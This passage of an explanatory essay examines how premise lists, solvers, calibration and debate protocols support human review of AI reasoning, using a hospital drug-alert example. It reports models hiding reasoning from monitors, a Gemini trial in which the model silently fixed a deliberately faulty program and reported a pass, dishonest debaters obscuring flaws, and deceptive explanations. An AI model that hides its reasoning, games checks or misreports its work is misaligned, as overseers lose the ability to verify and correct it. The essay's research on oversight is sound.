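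Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35% of consistently answered questions by this score. With Qwen2.5, misleading statements from other agents reduced accuracy by 16.0% on the high-scoring questions and 25.7% on the low-scoring ones. With the reasoning version of Qwen3, the reductions were 11.3% and 22.6%. The score therefore helps identify answers that a model will abandon under pressure. But the model initially answered every question in this comparison correctly, so the results don't show that the score separates true premises from false ones. Computing the score also requires the correct answers to all the questions, which the hospital lacks for m1. A practical version would have to score the related answers alone, or check whether they are consistent with one another.

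### Stated confidence and second opinions

A program can ask the model how confident it is, but the 2025 and 2026 literature gives little reason to use the reply as a probability without testing it first. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which both stated confidence and word probabilities were often poorly calibrated. Althoubi summarizes work showing that written reasoning raises a model's confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, and that reasoning models become more overconfident the longer they reason.

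Hospital staff could calibrate the model's ratings themselves. A pharmacist would check, say, 100 premises that the model rated at about 0.8 and count how many are true. If 80 are, the true rate for all such premises is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough for most alerts. The result applies only to the same model, prompt and kind of premise, so the pharmacist would need a new sample after changing any of them.

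If the score comes from a second model, one test that takes little compute is to ask that model separately about a premise and its negation. A model that accepts both "B blocks E" and "B does not block E" has made a mistake, and we can see this without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to find a minimum rate of shared error between two models. On four datasets, after they adjusted for the tendency to answer "yes", the pairs revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model was wrong without contradicting itself, for example by accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one, so this test alone cannot show that a premise is safe.

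### Is a rough number better than none?

If the 0.8 for m1 is made up, the 0.81 for the alert is made up too, and its second decimal place only makes it look like a measurement. But a solver without probabilities also uses a number, because admitting m1 outright treats its probability as 1, which is the least defensible value for a statement that nobody has checked.

A rough probability for a premise is better than treating the premise as certain only if the number is closer to the truth than 1 is. Suppose statements like m1 are true 70% of the time. Squared error, a common way to score forecasts, adds a penalty of (q − 0.7)² to a stated probability of q. The penalty is 0.09 for q = 1, 0.01 for q = 0.8 and 0.16 for q = 0.3. Any number between 0.4 and 1 is therefore better than certainty, but a number below 0.4 is worse than ignoring the uncertainty. Scores can be that misleading, since some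 change direction when reasoning is switched on.

The objection also applies to how a program displays its result. A program can show the alert without a number and state that it depends on m3 and either m1 or m2, all unchecked, instead of treating m1 as certain or giving it a rough probability. A doctor may find this more useful than "81%", which someone could easily mistake for the share of similar patients who come to harm.

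Rough numbers are more useful for deciding what to check. Under independence, an error of 0.1 in m3 changes the alert's probability by 0.09, compared with 0.045 for the same error in m1 and 0.018 in m2. A pharmacist should check m3 first and m1 second, and this order would be the same if m2 were 0.3 or 0.7. The provenance polynomial also shows that m3 matters most, but it treats m1 and m2 alike.

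### Counting each piece of evidence once

Reusing a program's own output as evidence is more harmful when the program works with probabilities. In the ProbLog program, the raised level of A has a probability of 0.9. Suppose the program saves "raised level" in the patient's record without its source, and later reads it back as an observation. Conditioning on that observation raises the probability of m1 from 0.8 to 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89 and that of the alert from 0.81 to 0.9, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug or the patient. If the program stores these new values and repeats the process, the probability of m1 rises to 0.94.

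A real blood test would justify the first of these increases if m1 and m2 were the only possible causes of a raised level. With provenance, the program can trace the saved level back to m1 and m2, which it has already counted, so the saved level should change nothing.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace each report back to one or more original observations. The right probability depends on the set of distinct observations, not on how many reports repeat them. For example, suppose a source has seven right answers and one wrong one on record, and all levels of reliability were considered equally likely before that record. In their model, a single report from this source raises the probability of a yes-or-no statement from 50% to 80%. Three copies of the report still give 80%, but a program that counts them as independent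 gets 98%.

Even two separate observations from this source give odds of 12 to 1, rather than the 16 to 1 that two independent observations would give, because both depend on the source's true reliability. The same applies to m1 and m2, which come from the same model.

Language models do not follow this rule reliably, even when the prompt states where each report came from. Huang and colleagues trained two small models to estimate probabilities from such reports. After ordinary training, adding eight reports that repeated an earlier observation shifted the estimates by about 1 unit of log-odds on average, enough to turn 50% into 73%. The models barely distinguished a copy from a new observation. Training that rewarded them for ignoring copies cut the shift by about 90%.

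Such training is unnecessary if ordinary software does the counting. Huang and colleagues' test program calculated the right answer for every standard prompt from the sources listed in it. A hospital program with a complete provenance record could do the same, and the language model would only have to propose premises and score each one.

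## What a list of premises does for human oversight

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too difficult for them to check directly. A list of premises seems well suited to this. If a model and a solver produce a derivation of 10,000 steps from twelve premises, a person checking one step per minute would need about four weeks of full-time work. If the solver has already checked every step, the person only has to decide whether the twelve premises are true and whether the conclusion means what it seems to mean.

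*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people who work on software verification, describes the same hope for AI-written programs. A person would read a short statement of what a program should do, and a prover would check the proof, which would be too long and boring for a person to read. The writers doubt that this is always possible, however intelligent the model is.

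A list of premises helps human oversight only if it is complete, short enough to read, and made up of items that a person can judge one by one. The alert in the drug example nearly meets these conditions. It depends on m3 and on either m1 or m2, and a pharmacist could probably look up all three in a reference book. Much of the AI work that people most need to oversee is further from meeting them.

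The conclusion needs as much care as the premises. The essay describes a trial in which an early version of Gemini was given a sorting program with a deliberate fault and asked to write a test for it. The model wrote the test but also corrected the program, and its report that the program had passed was true of the corrected version, not the original.

### Premises that stay unwritten

A list of premises can be incomplete because nobody recorded a dependency, as an earlier section described, or because the model never wrote the premise down. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer could look for premises there. But models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

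The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reported in early December that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while the limit for the earlier models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

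The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied its causes at OpenAI. They found that models reason better without writing when initial training has made them better at predicting text. They expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent.

A solver can force a model to state some of this hidden material. Suppose a model silently works out that the patient needs an alert. It could answer in prose without mentioning that drug A has a narrow safety margin, but if it has to use the solver and the three given rules, it must write that premise (m3), because the solver returns "unknown" without it. This requirement comes from the rules, so it holds however little the model writes about its reasoning. That is an advantage over reading a model's written reasoning,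 which becomes less informative as silent reasoning improves.

But the solver requires only the premises that the derivation uses. If the model supplies m2 on the assumption that the patient's kidneys work normally, no rule requires it to state that assumption. And if the model may write its own rules, it can replace m1, m2 and m3 with "anyone who takes A and B needs an alert". The derivation then has one step, and the list has one model-supplied premise. The list is complete, but the pharmacist learns nothing from it about enzymes or safety margins.

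The list reveals more when the rules divide the subject more finely. A hospital could rewrite r2 to require normal kidney function as a separate condition, and the model would then have to list it as a premise. But someone has to think of kidneys in advance and prevent the model from replacing the rule.

### When the list is too long to read

Suppose an engineer wants a proof that the control program of a nuclear reactor is safe. The premises could describe only the program's code, or also the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor. The essay on theorem proving uses this case to show how a statement grows as it covers more of the system. Leaving out the chip is risky because an attack called RowHammer can change data in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. An ordinary description of a chip does not allow for this. Including the chip gives reviewers another long document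 to check. Engineers often avoid the problem by proving that a program works regardless of how the lower layers behave, but many useful guarantees depend on those layers.

A list may also be long because the reviewer lacks an expert's concepts. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can justify to a layperson step by step. For a radiologist, "This shadow is a tumour" is a single premise. Spelling it out for somebody else could take hundreds of premises about shapes and densities, and the radiologist may not know what they are. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computations. An AI may be able to judge a computation in a short form, while the form a human could judge is far too long for the AI to write out. Shortening a list therefore often makes its items harder for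 the reviewer to judge.

Long lists are also more likely to contain an error. If each of 100 premises independently has a 1% chance of being false, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten false premises, which real reviewers may not, reduces this to about 10%, so even imperfect review is well worth the effort.

### How well people and models spot a false premise

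*AuXSpec* (2026) gives an example of careful expert review. One of its authors, who had experience with Lean, compared 300 formal program specifications with their English descriptions, without help from any model. To record an error, the reviewer had to produce a test that exposed it, a written analysis and a corrected file. The review found 21 of the 22 specifications confirmed to contain errors. The authors found the other only when they tried to prove that the program was correct.

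The reviewer caught 21 of the 22 errors that at least one method found, but that total excludes any errors both methods missed. The error rate was 9.7% for easy problems and 5.5% for hard ones. The hard specifications may have been better, but the rate for hard problems would also be lower if the reviewer missed more errors in complicated specifications.

Most people cannot read Lean and would have to rely on an English version of the list. *SaltBench* (2026) used AI readers to check 915 sentences from the comments and explanations of models that had been asked to explain their own Lean code. The readers confirmed 39 sentences (4.3%) as false, though seven to ten of these could be the readers' mistakes. At that rate, if errors are independent and each premise takes one sentence, an English list of 20 premises would have a 58% chance of misdescribing at least one. A translation by a model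 that has not seen the original text, as in *claimcheck*, is safer than the writer's own description.

A valid argument may also make a false premise more convincing. In an experiment reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people rated how much they believed news headlines after reading AI explanations, some of them deceptive. An explanation counted as logically valid if, were it true, the AI's verdict on the headline had to be right. When a deceptive explanation was invalid, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less on the rating scale (p = 0.02).

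This suggests that people use bad logic as a warning sign. A solver removes that sign because it accepts only valid arguments. The evidence is fairly weak, though. For true headlines, the coefficient was almost the same, a drop of 0.31 points, but not statistically significant. A deceptive explanation presumably argues that a true headline is false, so if bad logic only made explanations less persuasive, belief in true headlines should have risen.

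Small models can be very poor at noticing false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used 110 questions with false premises to test a model that runs on users' own devices. Some were about a property of something that doesn't exist. The right response was to correct the premise or decline to answer.

| Model | Invented an answer |
|---|---|
| On-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma | 26.4% |
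| Llama | 12.7% |
| Ministral | 7.3% |

The on-device model refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so its problem was a failure to recognize when it should not answer, rather than a general tendency to answer cautiously or boldly. The other three models were also small, so a hospital that wants a cheap model to screen premises should test several before choosing one.

None of these experiments directly measures how often reviewers find one false premise in a derivation that a machine has approved, which is what matters here. Researchers could easily test this by replacing a true premise with a false one that keeps the proof valid, showing a "verified" mark to only some reviewers, and counting how many in each group find the false premise.

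Reviewers also have to judge whether a premise suits the purpose, which may differ from whether it is true. The essay on theorem proving gives the example of `Classical.choice`, one of Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that uses it may show that a result exists without giving a way to compute it, which is useless to somebody who wanted a program. Another example is a proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves what the code does, assuming the code eventually stops. A reviewer could easily miss that assumption, although it may make the proof worthless for the code in question.

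### Which premise to check first

A reviewer who cannot check everything should start with the premises that matter most. In the previous section's version of the drug example, m1, m2 and m3 are independent and have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, so the alert has a probability of 0.81.

The importance of a premise is the alert's probability if the premise is true minus the alert's probability if the premise is false. This is also the change in the alert's probability per unit change in the premise's probability.

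- m3: 0.90 − 0 = 0.90
- m1: 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45
- m2: 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18

By this measure, the pharmacist should check m3 first and m2 last.

A model can push a false premise down the list by overrating an alternative, but not by rating the premise itself 0.99, because a premise's own probability has no effect on its own figure. Suppose m1 deserves 0.2 instead of 0.8. The figures for m2 and m3 are then 0.72 and 0.60, so m2 should come first. Overrating m1 made m2 look unimportant because m2 matters only when m1 is false.

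The calculation also leaves out how likely a check is to change anything. If a premise is almost certainly true, checking it is usually a waste of time, however much depends on it. A better measure is the average size of the change in the alert's probability once the pharmacist knows whether the premise is true. With independent premises, this is the importance multiplied by 2p(1 − p), where p is the premise's probability. The last column of the table instead assumes a correlation of 0.3 between m1 and m2, as in the previous section.

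| Premise | Importance | Average movement, independent premises | Average movement, m1 and m2 correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| m3 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| m1 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| m2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

By average movement, m3 ranks only just ahead of m1, and raising m3's probability from 0.90 to 0.92 would put m1 first. Accounting for the correlation between m1 and m2 puts m1 clearly first, because finding an error in m1 also casts doubt on m2. Unlike the simpler measure, this one lets a model hide a false premise by rating it close to 1, so the ratings should come from a source other than the model that wrote the premises.

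The best order also depends on the decision and on how long each check takes. Suppose the hospital shows every alert with a probability above 0.3. If the premises are independent, only a false m3 can stop the alert by itself. With the correlation, a false m1 can too. If m3 takes 20 minutes to check and m2 takes two, the pharmacist might as well check m2 first.

### False premises that nobody can locate

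Barnes and Christiano identified a harder problem while testing *debate*, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges. The debaters break a large question into smaller claims, choose one to argue about, and repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for the human to judge. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

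Their experiments, in which people played the debaters and argued about physics questions, showed that this often fails. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that neither side knows where its few flaws are. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and describe how to construct such an argument:

1. Start with an answer to defend, true or not.
2. Choose a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
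3. Make sure that the claim would help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might make it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and implies the answer, then repeat the process.

If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The debater defending the answer has almost certainly assumed something false, but doesn't know what. The honest debater can reply only that there is probably an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge sees a complicated argument and two conflicting estimates of the chance that it contains a flaw, and almost every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

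A solver removes some of these flaws. Barnes and Christiano count an argument as flawed if a claim does not follow from the claims below it, or if a claim at the bottom is wrong. A solver rules out steps that don't follow, so only false premises remain. But even two premises can be enough to defeat a reviewer, as a simplified example by Barnes and Christiano shows. It concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A dishonest debater argues that it cannot be split into smaller primes by choosing some number X and asserting two premises:

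- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

If X itself is not a factor, the conclusion follows. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 has smaller factors, so at least one premise is false. But a debater who could reliably tell which premise to attack for any X could find the factors. The list is complete and has only two items, yet a reviewer cannot judge either. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. They consider their physics arguments more realistic because those look much like honest ones.

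They conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search, or robust enough to be right unless many of its claims are wrong. For example, suppose a list has 1,000 premises and a reviewer checks 50 at random. If a single false premise can overturn the conclusion, the reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 false premises to overturn the conclusion, then whenever the conclusion fails, the reviewer has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Alternative derivations make a conclusion more robust, and a provenance polynomial shows whether they exist.

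### Debate with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. A *prover*, Alice, breaks the problem into subclaims. An *estimator*, Bob, only assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

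If Alice has built an obfuscated argument, she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable. In an example by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice has written a large program, and Bob suspects it has a bug but cannot find it. Alice has to provide enough tests to make it likely that the program works, even if Bob doubts each test a little, and Bob does not have to point to the faulty line.

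They prove that an honest prover can always win if it can break the problem into solvable subclaims in a *stable* way. They also prove that an honest estimator, using about as much computation as the prover, wins on average against a dishonest prover, even when the subclaims are obfuscated or the argument is unstable.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't have a large effect on the probability of its conclusion. An argument that needs 100 independent subclaims to be true can be unstable. If each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 37%. If Bob lowers each estimate to 0.98, this drops to 13%. Each of his estimates is off by only 0.01, so Alice has no large error to attack, even if the conclusion is true.

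Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when they are unstable, so it rejects both. This makes it harder for a false conclusion to get through, but it also excludes some true ones. Many long lists of premises are unstable because the conclusion needs every item. Anyone using such a list would have to find a more robust argument or a way to check every premise.

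The paper also shows that a false premise can be hard to find. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the probabilities of individual subclaims, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors later found and corrected the mistake.

Theorems about debate also do not establish how well a real judge will do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI debaters argued for opposing statements over three rounds and were not allowed to concede. Human judges corrected their judgments through these debates, but weaker AI models did not. This result is encouraging for human review and a reason not to assume that a weak model can replace the human.

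### Restated conclusions and careless approval

A model can undermine premise review by listing the conclusion as a premise in different words. As an earlier section showed, this is a serious problem for a program that only counts successful proofs. It is less serious for a human reviewer, because the restatement is easy to see in a short list. A solver can help by testing whether any model-supplied premise implies the conclusion by itself, but a person still has to check the results because the test will also flag some legitimate premises.

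A stricter remedy is to limit what a model may assume. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies models that learn from another model's feedback, sets such a limit in its instructions for judging mathematical solutions. A solution may use well-known facts from an undergraduate degree without proof, but the judge must mark it wrong if it relies on a more advanced result without proving that result in full. The instructions warn that a model might cite results that do not exist. Under this rule, the judge will sometimes reject a correct solution that cites a real theorem, but never has to decide whether an unfamiliar theorem is real.

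Another objection is that people will approve lists without reading them. The students who used a Lean-based proof checker, described in an earlier section, sometimes missed a mistranslation because the step had a green mark. A pharmacist who has approved 200 correct lists in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and the approval record won't show whether they did.

A hospital can measure this by planting false premises. Suppose it hides 20 in the lists that a pharmacist reviews over a month, and the pharmacist catches 15. The pharmacist's true catch rate for such errors is then probably between 53% and 89%. The planted errors must resemble the ones that models make, since obvious mistakes would inflate the measured catch rate. The hospital must also remove them before anyone uses the list to treat a patient. Asking reviewers to give a reason for each approval, much as *AuXSpec*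 required evidence for each error, would also help, but it would slow the work.

### Safety questions with no agreed formal statement

All of this assumes that somebody can state the question formally. The dispute over *guaranteed safe AI* is largely about how often that is possible. This approach, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed in 2024, requires a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification within that model.

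In the terms used here, the model of the world and the specification are premises or definitions, and the proof covers neither. This is a minor obstacle for some questions. "This program never reads memory that it does not own" has a fairly clear formal meaning, and engineers have proved such properties for real software. But to prove "This system will not harm anyone", somebody would have to define harm, decide who counts, and describe how people will respond to what the system does. Reasonable people disagree about the first two, and nobody has a reliable formal model for the third.

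Even for conventional software, the value of a proof can be unclear. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) revisits what security proofs mean after well-known successes such as seL4, the verified core of an operating system. The paper examines how much assurance such proofs give the people who use the software, and what side effects they have.

Supporters can reply that a proof can be useful without settling every question. A developer can prove narrow properties and leave the rest to testing and human judgment. The essay on theorem proving ends in roughly this position, despite its warnings. Its writers are working on verified AI-written software, and they think the most promising steps are better ways of finding out what people want a program to do, more secure proof checkers, and stronger tools for writing proofs.

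This is a good reply if everyone remembers how narrow the proved property is. But a company could prove something it can state easily and then describe its product as "provably safe". A list of premises offers some protection, because a critic can find the definition of "safe" there and object to it.

A formal system can also help when people disagree about a definition. Suppose two of the hospital's departments disagree about how narrow a safety margin has to be to justify an alert. The program can enter each definition as a separate assumption and show which alerts depend on each one. The departments may find that they disagree about only four drugs. They still have to decide for themselves what to do about those four.
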